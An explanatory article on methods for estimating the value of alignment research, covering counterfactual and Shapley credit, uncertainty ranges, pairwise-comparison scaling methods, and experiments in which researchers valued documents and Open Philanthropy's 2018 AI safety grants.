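# Numerical estimates of the value of alignment research

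## What is being estimated and in what units

Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Some definitions also cover an AI's goals and values, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that scientists still know little about whether today's systems have any, so in practice most research concerns only behaviour.

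Governments, companies and philanthropists fund alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Alignment Project*, which has backers of all three kinds, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. People try to estimate the value of alignment research mostly to help decide which projects to fund.

Few people have tried to estimate the value of alignment research numerically. Most of the public attempts come from researchers close to effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited money and time. They are typically small experiments with a handful of judges, or models whose builders supplied the inputs themselves. A few organisations come up repeatedly. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) is a nonprofit founded in 2019 to study forecasting and how people form beliefs. Rethink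 Priorities, established in 2018, does research across causes from animal welfare to AI. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, conducts safety research and trains new researchers. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a large philanthropic funder that began supporting AI safety in 2015.

### Why no trial or market supplies the number

To learn what a drug is worth, doctors give it to some patients and withhold it from others. The outcome that matters most for alignment research is whether advanced AI ends in catastrophe, and that will happen once or not at all, in one world. Nobody can rerun history without a given paper, as the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, points out. (Sempere wrote the piece some years before publishing it, for the charity evaluator SoGive.)

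Smaller measurements are of limited help. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that nobody can directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI, so researchers have to work on proxies, and a paper may greatly improve a proxy while barely improving alignment itself. Researchers also have no set of past disasters to work from, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that the field lacks base rates and well-defined failure modes.

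Market prices are an unreliable measure of the value of alignment research. A price reflects value when the people who benefit are the ones who pay, but Coefficient Giving (2025) argues that the benefits of research spread too widely for anyone to charge for them, and that AI companies collect the rewards of more capable systems while much of the risk falls on other people. A safety researcher's salary is therefore evidence of what the work is worth to the company, which could be far from what it is worth to everyone else.

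### An invented paper

Evaluators can estimate the value of four different things. A research output is a finished work such as a paper, a dataset or a post. A grant is the money that paid for it. A researcher's year is an amount of labour that may yield several outputs or none. A programme, such as a fellowship or a workshop, produces researchers or redirects them. Evaluators who confuse these can reach very different estimates even when they agree on the facts.

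Suppose a team uses a grant to write a paper that shows how to detect when a language model is concealing what it knows, and having this result now rather than never is worth 100 units. If nobody else would have funded the team or found the result, the paper and the grant are each worth 100 units.

Now suppose there was an 80% chance that another funder would have paid for the paper. The paper is still worth 100, but the grant is worth 20, plus whatever good the other funder did with the money it saved.

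Suppose instead that a second team would have published the same result six months later. Then the first paper only makes the result available six months sooner, and its value depends on how quickly a result loses value with delay. In its models of training programmes, the Center for AI Safety treats research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research done today. Applying that rate to results is a stretch, but it would make the later version worth about 89 units, so the early paper adds only 11. If we also account for the second funder, the grant is worth about 2. If the second team sees the paper, drops its project and does something else useful, the grant is worth somewhat more.

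So one paper of fixed quality supports figures from 100 down to 2. This is why Sempere told the judges in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* to value the grants rather than the projects, some of which could have found money elsewhere. A grant to such a project might still matter by giving the funder influence or seeding a field.

### Counterfactual value and shared credit

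The calculation above uses counterfactual value, the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise:

Counterfactual value = value of the world with the contribution − value of the world without it

The second term needs a specific alternative. QURI's example is a presidential candidate, who can be valued only against a rival.

When several people contribute to the same thing, their counterfactual values can sum to more or less than the value they create together. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, imagines two donors, Alice and Bob, with $1,000 each. Together they can fund a $2,000 project that yields 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project that yields 10. If both back the joint project, it depends on each donor's money, so each has a counterfactual value of 15. The two values sum to 30, twice the good that exists. Neither donor has a reason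 to switch, because each compares 15 with 10, so the world gets 15 units when it could have had 20. Counterfactual values can also be too low. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and since either would have done it without the other, each has a counterfactual value of zero.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides credit so that the shares add up to the total. Each contributor's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. Contributors who play identical parts get equal shares, so Newton and Leibniz get half each, and someone who never adds anything gets nothing. Alice and Bob would get 7.5 each from the joint project, which is less than the 10 each would get alone, so they work separately and produce 20 units in total.

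For the invented paper, the first team adds 100 units if it arrives first and 11 if it arrives second, for an average of about 55. The second team adds 89 if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives second, for an average of about 45. The teams' counterfactual values are 11 and 0.

Sempere argued in 2019 that funders should use Shapley values rather than counterfactual values. The argument is good when funders can coordinate or want to add up credit across a field without double counting. But a funder whose decision will not change what others do wants to know what its own money changes, which is the counterfactual value. A grant to a third mathematician who was equally sure to invent calculus would have a Shapley value of a third of the value of calculus, even though calculus would have been invented without the grant. Shapley values also depend on who counts as one contributor. In one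 of Sempere's examples, a charity sends vaccination reminders that work only because a government provides the vaccines. The charity's credit drops from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000 if the government is counted as ten agencies instead of one. The number of combinations to consider also doubles with each new contributor. For the Open Philanthropy grants, Sempere asked for counterfactual values because "estimating the Shapley value is a headache".

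### Before or after, next dollar or all dollars

A funder judges a grant before the work is done, while an evaluator often judges it afterwards. A project with a one in ten chance of a result worth 100 units, and otherwise worth nothing, has an expected value of 10 units beforehand. Afterwards it is worth either 100 or nothing, and neither figure is much evidence of whether the funder chose well. Sempere's judges estimated value after the fact, on the grounds that it is harder to reconstruct what one should have expected of a finished project, and that hindsight biases the attempt. The drawback is that luck gets counted as merit, at least when there are only a few grants to evaluate.

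Cost-effectiveness, the value per dollar, can also be average or marginal. The average is everything a field has achieved divided by everything it has spent, and the marginal figure is the good that the next dollar would do. If a field has spent $100 million and produced 1,000 units, the average is 10 units per million dollars, but the best projects probably got their money first, so the next million might buy only 2. A donor deciding where to give needs the marginal figure. Modellers often settle for the average, because the effect of a whole field is large enough to picture, while the chance that one more researcher averts a catastrophe is too small to grasp intuitively. Scale can also change how individual programmes compare. The Center for AI Safety warns that a social event may be more cost-effective than a prize competition when both have small budgets, but less cost-effective when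 both have large ones.

### Units, from easy to important

The least demanding option is to estimate relative values, which need no unit. A relative value states the worth of one item as a multiple of another's; for example, one paper may be worth three times as much as another. The judge has to assume that a single notion of value covers both items and that the ratios are consistent, so that if A is worth twice B and B is worth three times C, then A is worth six times C.

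Relative values also preserve information that estimates in a common unit can lose. QURI asks how much good it does to give an average person $1, and suggests a range of 0.001 to 100 minutes of healthy life. For $5 the range would be 0.005 to 500. Someone who saw only those two ranges, and treated them as independent, would conclude that $1 had about a one in three chance of being worth more than $5. But we know that $5 is worth close to 5 times as much as $1, even though we don't know how many minutes either is worth. Similarly, we may know the relative value of two papers on the same topic better than the value of either in a common unit.

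Funders cannot tell from a relative value whether either of the papers it compares was worth having. For that, they need to anchor the value to some other quantity, and research labour is the easiest to count. The Center for AI Safety uses quality-adjusted research years, which weight a year's work by who does it and on what topic. Using this unit assumes that an hour of one researcher's time exchanges at a steady rate for an hour of another's on a different subject, and that labour is a fair proxy for results. The unit also gives no credit to work by politicians or lobbyists, however much that work might improve safety.

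Another unit is the basis point of existential risk, which is one hundredth of a percentage point in the probability of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. To convert research years into basis points, an evaluator must assume how large the risk is, how much of it research could remove, and whether the companies building AI will use what the researchers find. The Center for AI Safety declined to make this conversion in its main models because of the "strong assumptions" involved.

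The last unit is the life-year, which allows comparison with medicine, where the standard unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), one year of healthy life lost. If we count only the 8 billion people alive now, one basis point of extinction risk amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, or 32 million life-years if people have on average 40 years left. An evaluator who also counts a trillion future people gets about 100 million expected lives lost, and no measurement will settle whether to include them.

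The dollar value of a basis point can be much higher than the price a funder should pay for it. If a charity can save a life for about $5,000, saving the 800,000 lives that a basis point represents would cost $4 billion. That figure is relevant to a choice between AI safety and global health, but a funder choosing among safety projects should ask how cheaply it can buy a basis point. Sempere compares this to buying headphones. His were worth at least $6,000 to him in productivity and peace of mind, but he would have been foolish to pay that when excellent ones cost under $500.

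### Ranges and their middles

Because these quantities are uncertain, estimators usually give a 90% interval, a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. In Guesstimate, a spreadsheet for uncertain numbers, a user can type "1 to 100". According to Guesstimate's *Input Types*, the program treats 1 as the 5th percentile and 100 as the 95th.

The range also needs a probability distribution. The usual choice is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. This suits quantities that are uncertain by a factor rather than an amount, because the true value is as likely to be ten times above the median as ten times below it. The median is the geometric mean of the endpoints, or the square root of their product. For "1 to 100" that is √(1 × 100) = 10, compared with a halfway point of 50.5.

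The average of the distribution is higher than the median, at about 27, because a few very high values pull it up. Widening the range to "1 to 1,000" raises the median from 10 to about 32, but it raises the average from about 27 to about 287. A funder who cares about expected value should in principle use the average, which depends heavily on the top of the range, where the estimator has least reason to be confident.

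Estimators also use the geometric mean to combine several people's answers. If three judges answer 1, 10 and 100, the geometric mean is 10 and the ordinary mean is 37, mostly because of the answer of 100. The geometric mean doesn't work when an answer is zero or negative. Sempere had this problem with the Open Philanthropy grants, because some judges thought some of the grants might have done harm. A lognormal distribution can't represent that possibility, since it covers only positive values.

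### Ten ways to get a number

In the piece for SoGive, Sempere lists ten strategies for estimating the value of work on existential risk. The verdicts in the table are Sempere's; the second column shows what each strategy would involve for alignment research.

| Strategy | In practice | Feasible? | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Run history with and without the research | Impossible | No |
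| Shapley values | Run history for every combination of contributors | Even more impossible | No |
| Natural experiments | Compare fellows just above and just below an admission cut-off | Unlikely | No |
| Direct reduction in existential risk | Guess the odds at each step from research to a safer world | With effort | Maybe |
| Relative value comparison | Ask judges how many times better one item is than another | Yes | Maybe |
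| Intermediate outputs | Count papers, insights or mentoring, adjusted for quality | Yes | Yes |
| Sanity checks or thresholds | Ask whether a project is clearly good or clearly bad value | Yes | Yes |
| Other funders as a benchmark | Compare with what an existing fund supports | Yes | Not really |
| Expert intuition | Trust an experienced grantmaker | Yes | In moderation |
| Impact rubric | Add up scores on a checklist | Yes | No |

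Shapley values are "even more impossible" than trials because they require a separate world for every combination of contributors, while a simple counterfactual compares only two. Sempere suggests a crude version that anyone can use, reducing an estimate in proportion to the number of people whose help the result required. The objection to rubrics is that a project with twice the score need not be twice as good, and could even be worse if the rubric gives too little weight to what matters.

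Sempere's preference for intermediate outputs is understandable. Rethink Priorities likewise lists what it has produced and the immediate effects, because its ultimate impact is hard to measure. But counts alone can't compare an organisation that has published six good papers with one that has mentored twenty students. The evaluator also needs an exchange rate between papers and students, and to get one must either estimate the effect of each on existential risk or ask somebody which is worth more and by how much.

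## Turning pairwise comparisons into a scale of value

The most direct way to get an exchange rate is to ask someone for it. In 2021 Sempere built a web application called the utility function extractor, which shows its user two items at a time. (In economics, a utility function gives every option a number, with higher numbers for better options.) The user enters the ratio of the two items' values, and after enough answers the program places all the items on a single scale. Suppose a user judges Claude Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding text of information theory, to be 50 times as valuable as Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. That user would be indifferent between one paper as fundamental as Shannon's and 50 books as valuable as Kahneman's.

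Sempere deliberately let users of his comparison app define value for themselves (*Simple comparison polling to create utility functions*, 2021). When six researchers used the app to compare 15 documents, some didn't know what "value" referred to, so he resolved to specify counterfactual, Shapley or total value in future (*Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*).

### Which pairs to compare

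Fifteen items make 105 possible pairs. The extractor needs at most 45 of them because it picks pairs by merge sort, a standard sorting algorithm. Merge sort splits the list in half repeatedly until every piece holds one item, then merges the pieces into ordered piles. To merge two piles, the user repeatedly compares the lowest remaining item in each, and the lower one goes onto a new pile, until one pile runs out. For n items, the number of comparisons grows roughly as n log n instead of n².

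Suppose a user is ranking three papers, P, Q and R. The user first compares Q and R, and answers that Q is worth 10 times R. The program then merges P into this ordered list, starting at the bottom. The user answers that P is worth 100 times R, which leaves open whether P belongs above or below Q. The user therefore compares P and Q next, and answers that P is worth twice Q. The order, from most to least valuable, is now P, Q, R. If the user had placed P below R, the program would have skipped the last comparison, since P would also have to be below Q.

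Merge sort skips any comparison whose result follows from earlier answers, so a user can't enter a cycle, such as preferring P to Q, Q to R and R to P. This simplifies the arithmetic, but it also means that the absence of cycles is no evidence that the user's preferences are coherent.

The sizes of the answers can still conflict. In Sempere's example, the user says that P is worth 100 times R, but also that P is worth 2 times Q and Q is worth 10 times R, which would make P worth only 20 times R. Sempere comments that we can still be fairly sure of the order, and that P is worth between 20 and 100 times R. If the user had compared everything with R alone, they would have answered 100 for P and 10 for Q, and the inconsistency would not have shown up. This was Sempere's main reason for using pairs, although he grants that comparing everything with one fixed item is simpler and may reduce noise.

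### Averaging over routes

To turn the answers into a scale, Sempere gives one item a value of 1 and works out the others by following chains of answers back to it. In his illustration, item A is the reference and the answers link B to A by three routes:

- B is worth 3 times X, X is worth 2 times Y, and Y is worth 10 times A, so B is worth 60 times A.
- B is worth 5 times N, and N is worth 4 times A, so B is worth 20 times A.
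- B is worth 25 times A by direct comparison.

The combined value is the geometric mean, (60 × 20 × 25)^(1/3) = 30,000^(1/3), or about 31.

A perfectly consistent evaluator would have reached the same number by all three routes, so the spread between them measures inconsistency. Sempere quantifies it with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the geometric mean. The standard deviation of 60, 20 and 25 is about 18, which gives a coefficient of about 0.57. Dividing by the mean makes items of very different value comparable, so estimates of 1, 2 and 3 have the same coefficient as estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The reference item always has a coefficient of zero, however unsure the evaluator is about it. The coefficient also detects only inconsistencies within one sitting. Sempere showed two sets of answers about the same documents, given on different occasions,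 that were fairly different, and he suggested repeating the exercise to find out how noisy a person's estimates are.

When only some routes are counted, the choice of reference can change how much better one paper is than another, though it should only affect the units. Sempere's *Utility Tools*, the code that processes the answers, uses only monotonic routes, which only go up or only go down the order. With R as the reference, P has two such routes, which give 100 and 20, for a geometric mean of about 45. Q has only the direct answer of 10, because a route from Q up to P and back down to R doesn't count. So P comes out at 4.5 times Q. With P as the reference, the only monotonic route between P and Q is the direct answer, and P comes out at twice Q.

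Routes also overlap, so an odd answer in the middle of the order can be counted many more times than an equally odd answer at the edge, which is counted once.

### Fitting all the answers at once

The statistician Jonas Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, proposed a regression instead. He assumes that the evaluator has a true subjective value for each item, and that each answer is the ratio of two of these values multiplied by some random error. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference:

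log(answer for i against j) = βᵢ − βⱼ + σε

Here βᵢ is the logarithm of item i's value, ε is random noise with standard deviation 1, and σ is the size of the noise. The reference item has β = 0. Least squares then finds the βs that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the answers and the fitted differences.

For the three papers, let R be the reference and write p and q for the natural logarithms of the values of P and Q. The answers are p − q = 0.69 (the logarithm of 2), p = 4.61 (of 100) and q = 2.30 (of 10). No pair of values satisfies all three, so we minimise

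(p − q − 0.69)² + (p − 4.61)² + (q − 2.30)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2p − q = 5.30 and 2q − p = 1.61, so p = 4.07 and q = 2.84. Converting back from logarithms gives P a value of about 58 times R and Q a value of about 17 times R.

| Comparison | Evaluator's answer | Fitted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| P against Q | 2 | 3.4 |
| P against R | 100 | 58 |
| Q against R | 10 | 17 |

The direct and indirect answers for P and R differed by a factor of 5. Least squares spreads this discrepancy equally over the three answers, changing each by a factor of 5^(1/3), or about 1.7. The ratios would be the same if P or Q were the reference.

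Moss's method is still an average over routes, but a more complete one. *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean* (2017) proves that the least-squares solution equals the geometric mean over all spanning trees. A spanning tree is a set of answers that connects every item without forming a loop. Three papers have three spanning trees, each leaving out one answer. The trees put P at 100, 20 and 100 times R, and Q at 10, 10 and 50 times R. The geometric means are again 58 and 17. The 50 comes from going through P, the detour that the monotonic rule excludes.

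A regression also gives standard errors. In the example these are very large, because estimating two unknown values from three answers leaves only one answer for estimating the noise. The 95% confidence interval for P runs from about 1/15,000 of the estimate to about 15,000 times it. More answers help, but perhaps not enough. From one researcher's 36 answers, Moss estimated that Shannon's paper was between about 135 and 150,000 times as valuable as the reference.

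The noise σ summarizes an evaluator's inconsistency in one number. It is 0.93 in the example, so a typical answer is off by a factor of about 2.5. A few extreme answers can greatly inflate σ. One researcher's σ fell from 2.22 to 0.87 when Moss removed four answers, so he recommends robust regression, which gives outliers less influence.

Moss's method also doesn't require merge sort. The questions only have to connect all the items, directly or through other items. If an evaluator compared theory papers only with each other and policy papers only with each other, we could multiply every policy value by a thousand without contradicting any answer. Fourteen questions are enough to connect 15 items, but estimating the noise takes more. As long as the items are connected, the organiser can ask about whichever pairs are most useful, repeat a question after a while, and allow cycles.

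Moss and Sempere disagree about whether evaluators should try to be consistent. Sempere wanted evaluators to see the discrepancies in their answers and correct them on reflection. Moss advises against trying to be consistent, because if evaluators remember earlier answers and calculate the rest, the result depends on the order of the questions. He would rather collect many independent answers and let the regression average out the errors. This makes sense if the inconsistencies are random. But if an evaluator put P at 100 times R because they forgot that someone else was about to publish the same result, they could correct the mistake on a second look, while averaging would only reduce its effect.

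Moss combines several evaluators' judgments with a mixed-effects model, which assumes that each person has a noisy version of a common set of values and reports it with further noise. The model therefore treats differences between people as errors around a shared truth. Moss acknowledges that people may instead be estimating different things, since only some of them may consider how soon someone else would have invented information theory.

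### Better or worse, and by how much

Psychologists and statisticians have been building scales from comparisons for about a century, mostly from the easier question of which item is better. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person's impression of each item varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve. The more two curves overlap, the more often people will disagree about which item is better, so the rate of disagreement shows how far apart the items are. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model in 1952, in which

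probability of choosing A over B = value of A / (value of A + value of B)

If judges choose A three times out of four, A has three times the value of B.

These models infer how much two items differ in value from how often evaluators disagree about which is better, so their estimates are unreliable when everyone agrees. Practically everybody would choose $5 over $1, so the Bradley–Terry ratio between them is close to infinite, although the true ratio is about 5. Similarly, the models can't distinguish a paper that is slightly but obviously better than another from one that is a thousand times better. Better-or-worse answers are enough for ranking proposals, but a funder who wants to know whether one project is worth ten times as much money as another needs to ask evaluators how many times more valuable it is, which is harder to answer and depends more on their sense of scale.

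Some of that extra difficulty comes from giving ranges. Later versions of the extractor accept ranges such as "1 to 10", and Moss shows how to give wide ranges less weight in the regression. He is not convinced that ranges are worth the effort, because the scatter of an evaluator's point estimates already contains information about which items they find hard to judge.

### Negative values and different scales

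Negative estimates, which made the geometric mean unusable for some of the Open Philanthropy grants, are also a problem for Moss's regression, because a negative ratio has no logarithm. A negative ratio is also ambiguous, because "A is −3 times as valuable as B" could mean either that A is harmful or that B is.

Sempere's fix was to mix distributions instead of averaging numbers. If one route puts a grant at around −2 and another at around 8, the program draws half its samples from each estimate, which gives a combined distribution with a mean of 3. This works for both positive and negative values, but the combined distribution has two peaks, and its mean falls between them, at a value neither route gave. The mean is also an ordinary arithmetic mean again, so the largest answer dominates it. Averaging many noisy answers normally narrows the estimate, but a mixture keeps all the noise as if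 it were real uncertainty about the grant.

Evaluators also differ in how widely they spread their values. In the experiment with 15 documents, one researcher's values covered about 5 orders of magnitude and another's nearly 13. If two such people rank the items in opposite orders, the geometric mean will mostly follow the ranking of the one with the wider scale.

Sempere's next version gave evaluators equal weight by converting each person's values to shares of that person's total. A commenter on the experiment suggested using z-scores, which are calculated by subtracting the evaluator's average from each value and dividing by the evaluator's standard deviation. The table applies both methods to two invented evaluators who agree on the order of three papers. Its z-scores are calculated from the logarithms of the values.

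| Paper | Narrow evaluator | Share | Wide evaluator | Share | z-score for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 1 | 0.9% | 1 | 0.0001% | −1.2 |
| Middle | 10 | 9% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Best | 100 | 90% | 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1.2 |

Averaging the shares makes the middle paper worth about 10 times the worst, which is almost exactly the narrow evaluator's opinion. The wide evaluator gave nearly 100% to the best paper, so their shares for the other two barely affect the averages. The geometric mean of the two opinions would be 100. Shares are also unreliable when some values are negative, because the total that each value is divided by can be close to zero.

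The z-scores are identical, so they no longer show the disagreement. But a funder needs to know whether the best paper is worth 10 times the next one or 1,000 times. At 10 times, it may be sensible to fund both, while at 1,000 times the funder should put almost any amount of effort into finding the best. Z-scores are appropriate if people differ only in how they use numbers, as some teachers mark more generously than others, but nobody has shown that this explains the differences between evaluators of research.

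### Trees, points and functions

For the Open Philanthropy grants, Sempere's participants also filled in a hierarchical tree. He sorted the nine grants into five categories, such as AI governance and abstract alignment research, and chose a reference grant in each. Participants compared the other grants with the reference in their category, and then compared the categories with a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. For example, if a grant is worth half its reference, and the reference is worth 3 Christiano-years, the grant is worth 1.5. If a grant in another category is worth twice its reference, and that reference is worth a quarter of a Christiano-year, the grant is worth 0.5. The first grant is then worth three times as much as the second.

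The tree takes nine answers, while merge sort could need 21, and evaluators mostly compare similar grants. One more answer can connect the whole tree to an outside unit. For example, one participant valued a Christiano-year at a 0.03% reduction in existential risk, or 3 basis points. But the tree has only one route between any two grants, so it can't reveal inconsistent answers, and a bad guess about a category shifts the value of every grant in it. At least one participant found the tree painful to fill in.

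Later in the same experiment, Sempere asked people to divide roughly 100 units of value among the grants. Some preferred this to comparing pairs. It makes each evaluator's answers consistent with one another, and the ratios are easy to calculate. For example, a grant with 71 units is worth about 3.4 times as much as one with 21. But this method probably compresses the scale. Someone who considers one grant a thousand times as valuable as another would have to give the lesser one under a tenth of a unit, and few people think naturally in such small amounts.

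Ozzie Gooen of QURI has worked on how to store the answers these methods produce. He uses a relative value function, which is code that takes the names of any two items and returns a probability distribution for the ratio of their values. The function uses a joint distribution, represented as a large set of imagined worlds in which every item has a value. It divides one item's value by the other's within each world and collects the resulting ratios.

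For example, suppose two papers are about the same technique. The technique may turn out to be worth anything from 1 to 1,000 units, and the second paper contributes 2 to 3 times as much to it as the first. The values of both papers rise and fall with the value of the technique, but their ratio stays between about 2 and 3. Separate ranges for the two papers would lose this information, as they did for $1 and $5.

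The evaluator writes about one line of code per item, and the program can fill in a table of every pair. Each world holds actual values and not just ratios, so negative numbers are a problem only when someone wants a ratio. Relative values may also remain usable after a change of units. Gooen suggested to Sempere that an evaluator who decides the future is larger than they had thought would have to revise every estimate of absolute value, while many of the ratios would stay about the same. But the format requires programming skills and special software, and the evaluator still has to decide what numbers to put in. Sempere thinks relative values may remain promising as a format even if they disappoint as a quick way to get estimates from people.

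### Letting language models fill in the gaps

Human comparisons are slow to collect. Deep Funding, a project to pay for the open-source software that the cryptocurrency network Ethereum depends on, asks jurors which of two pieces of software matters more and by how much. According to *Lessons from Building Verdict*, its first phase yielded about 650 comparisons from 45 jurors in nine months. The project covers about 4,300 software repositories, so jurors would never compare most of them.

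*distilled human judgment reifying ai alignment* describes the organisers' solution, a competition. Entrants, who don't know which pairs the jurors have judged, submit AI models that assign a weight to every repository. A scoring program compares these weights with the jurors' ratios using a version of least squares, and the most accurate models jointly determine how to divide more than $170,000. The same arrangement could work for alignment research, with people making a few careful comparisons to select a model that values thousands of papers.

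A scale built from pairwise comparisons depends on the quality of the human answers. *deepfunding jury analysis* (kronosapiens, 2025), a volunteer's study of 611 answers, found that two jurors agreed on the more important project in 89% of cases when the projects were diverse, but only 63% when they were similar. Gasquez, in *Deep Funding*, objects that asking "how much better" makes answers depend on the order of the questions and that jurors use different scales. He adds that the formula for combining the answers has a very large effect on who gets paid. This is unsurprising when jurors can enter multipliers up to 1,024, or ten doublings. Under least squares, an error of ten doublings counts a hundred times as much as an error of one doubling, while a Bradley–Terry formula ignores the multiplier. Deep Funding has since added an AI model that helps jurors vote. This should speed up voting,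 but if jurors rely on the model, their answers will be a less independent test of the competing models.

Researchers disagree about whether language models judge papers better by comparing pairs than by rating each paper. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) had models compare submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and found that this picked out highly cited papers better than rating did. However, the selected papers were less novel in topic and came disproportionately from certain institutions. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) tested both methods against human reviewers' scores for 232 ICLR submissions. Ratings ordered the papers as well as comparisons did, but were too high. Once corrected, the ratings agreed with the reviewers better than Elo, the chess rating system and a close relative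 of Bradley–Terry, and took 24% as many calls to the model. The two results are compatible because citations and reviewers' scores measure different things, and neither is the value of a paper.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested language models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models were close to chance. Fable 5 did almost as well, at 58%, when it scored one proposal at a time.

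TASTE asks only which of two proposals is better, but the models answer with a probability, which the Bradley–Terry formula could convert into a ratio of the proposals' values. These ratios would be unstable. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. A drop from 60% to 35% would change a proposal's estimated value from 1.5 times its rival's to about half its rival's.

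## How far evaluators disagree

When Sempere tried the comparison app on six researchers in March 2022, he hoped to create a unit of research value. He expected their answers to agree closely enough that combining them would give a best guess at the truth. Forecasters could then have predicted how the group would value a new project, and funders could have paid accordingly. The answers varied so much that he decided to work on better ways of asking and averaging before building anything on them.

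### Fifteen documents

The six judges in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* were Fin Moorhouse, Gavin Leech, Jaime Sevilla, Linch Zhang, Misha Yagudin and Ozzie Gooen. Sempere expected their opinions to influence several million dollars of grants over the years. Each spent one to two hours comparing 15 documents, which ranged from a comment on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, to Shannon's paper on information theory. The reference document was *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a paper on how measures become unreliable when people optimise for them.

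The judges ranked the documents in fairly similar orders, with some exceptions. Zhang thought one of his own posts was quite valuable and others did not, although he rated another of his pieces lower than most of the group did. Moorhouse ranked a database of organisations unusually high. But similar rankings are easy to get when the documents are this different. The Deep Funding jurors also agreed much more often about diverse projects than about similar ones.

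The judges disagreed much more about how far apart the documents were in value. Moorhouse's values covered 5.1 orders of magnitude, so the best document was worth about 126,000 times the worst. Leech's covered 12.6, a factor of about 4 trillion. The average range was 7.6. Fifteen ranked documents have 14 gaps between neighbours, and the average gap was a factor of about 2.3 for Moorhouse and 8 for Leech. Two people could easily differ by that much on a single comparison, and over 14 gaps the difference compounds to more than seven orders of magnitude.

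One commenter on the experiment thought a very wide scale was right. He argued that a certain wiki stub had 100,000 times fewer readers than Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, concerned an issue over 1,000 times less important, and contained 1,000 times fewer new points, for a combined difference of 11 orders of magnitude. Multiplying these ratios works if value is proportional to each factor and the factors are independent. It fails if, for example, a stub with few readers reaches the one person who needs it. Another commenter cited an essay arguing that charities within one field probably differ by less than a factor of 5.

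The judges also contradicted themselves. Yagudin's answers along one chain made a document 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly he said 33. Leech tried to be consistent and mostly succeeded, yet one pair of documents differed by a factor of 10 by one calculation and 10,000 × 1 × 5 = 50,000 by another. If each discrepancy is spread equally over the four answers involved, as least squares would do, each of those answers was off by a factor of about 1.9 for Yagudin and about 8 for Leech, which is about the average gap between neighbouring documents for Leech. Errors of this size would make any particular ratio nearly useless, but they would swap only some neighbours and leave the overall order intact.

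### Nine grants

In September 2022 Sempere published a second experiment, on the nine AI safety grants of more than $10,000 that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018. The grants were old enough for some of their results to be visible. They totalled about $4.1 million. The largest were $1,145,000 for safety research at UC Berkeley and $1,135,000 for a fellowship programme, and the smallest were two of $100,000. Gooen, Leech, Sevilla and Yagudin took part again, joined by the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan and an anonymous participant.

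Participants valued the grants first with the comparison app and then with the hierarchical tree. After seeing both sets of results side by side, they gave a best guess for each grant. About a month after the first estimates, they discussed the grants for an hour and then estimated again. The process took each person two to three hours.

Five participants used both methods on nine grants, producing 45 pairs of 90% intervals, each pair from the same person for the same grant. In 19 of these pairs, the two intervals did not overlap. One participant's intervals did not overlap for six of the nine grants, and another's for only one.

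That is too many failures for well-calibrated 90% intervals. If each interval has a 90% chance of containing the true value, both contain it at least 80% of the time, and two intervals that contain the same value must overlap. So we should expect at most 20% of the pairs, or 9 out of 45, not to overlap. The 45 cases are not independent, since a bad guess about one branch of the tree shifts the estimates for several grants, but participants were very probably overconfident. Sempere also thought the ranges were too narrow, and suggested that some people may have been estimating a grant's expected value, which is less uncertain than its actual value.

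Many participants thought a single grant accounted for most of the total value, and the group widely regarded several grants as close to worthless. The participant Sempere calls Researcher 4 gave 71 points out of 100 to a $429,770 grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI. The second-highest score, 21.2 points, went to scholarships for two students, Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov. Researcher 4 therefore valued the Oxford grant about 3.3 times as highly as the scholarships.

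A funder also has to consider the price. According to the funder's description, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships*, the scholarships cost approximately $159,000.

| | Points | Cost | Points per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford University | 71 | $429,770 | 16.5 |
| Scholarships | 21.2 | about $159,000 | 13.3 |
| Other seven grants together | 7.8 | about $3,555,000 | 0.2 |

Per dollar, the Oxford grant was only about 1.2 times as good as the scholarships. The funder's $159,000 figure for the scholarships was an estimate, because tuition and exchange rates could change, and the scholarships would have been better per dollar if they had cost less than about $128,000. Both grants were further ahead of the other seven per dollar than in total value. The Oxford grant was worth 9 times as much as those seven together, but about 75 times as much per dollar. Researcher 4's numbers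 don't show which of the top two a funder should prefer, though they strongly imply that most of the $4.1 million went to the wrong places. One person's numbers aren't enough to support that conclusion, especially since this person's two methods disagreed on five of the nine grants.

### What the discussion changed

After the discussion, participants' intervals mostly overlapped. On a scale where all nine grants were supposed to add up to about 100, one person's final interval for the Oxford grant ran from 0.1 to 1,000. The other five people gave −16 to 54, 20 to 180, 23 to 233, 41 to 124 and 48 to 90.

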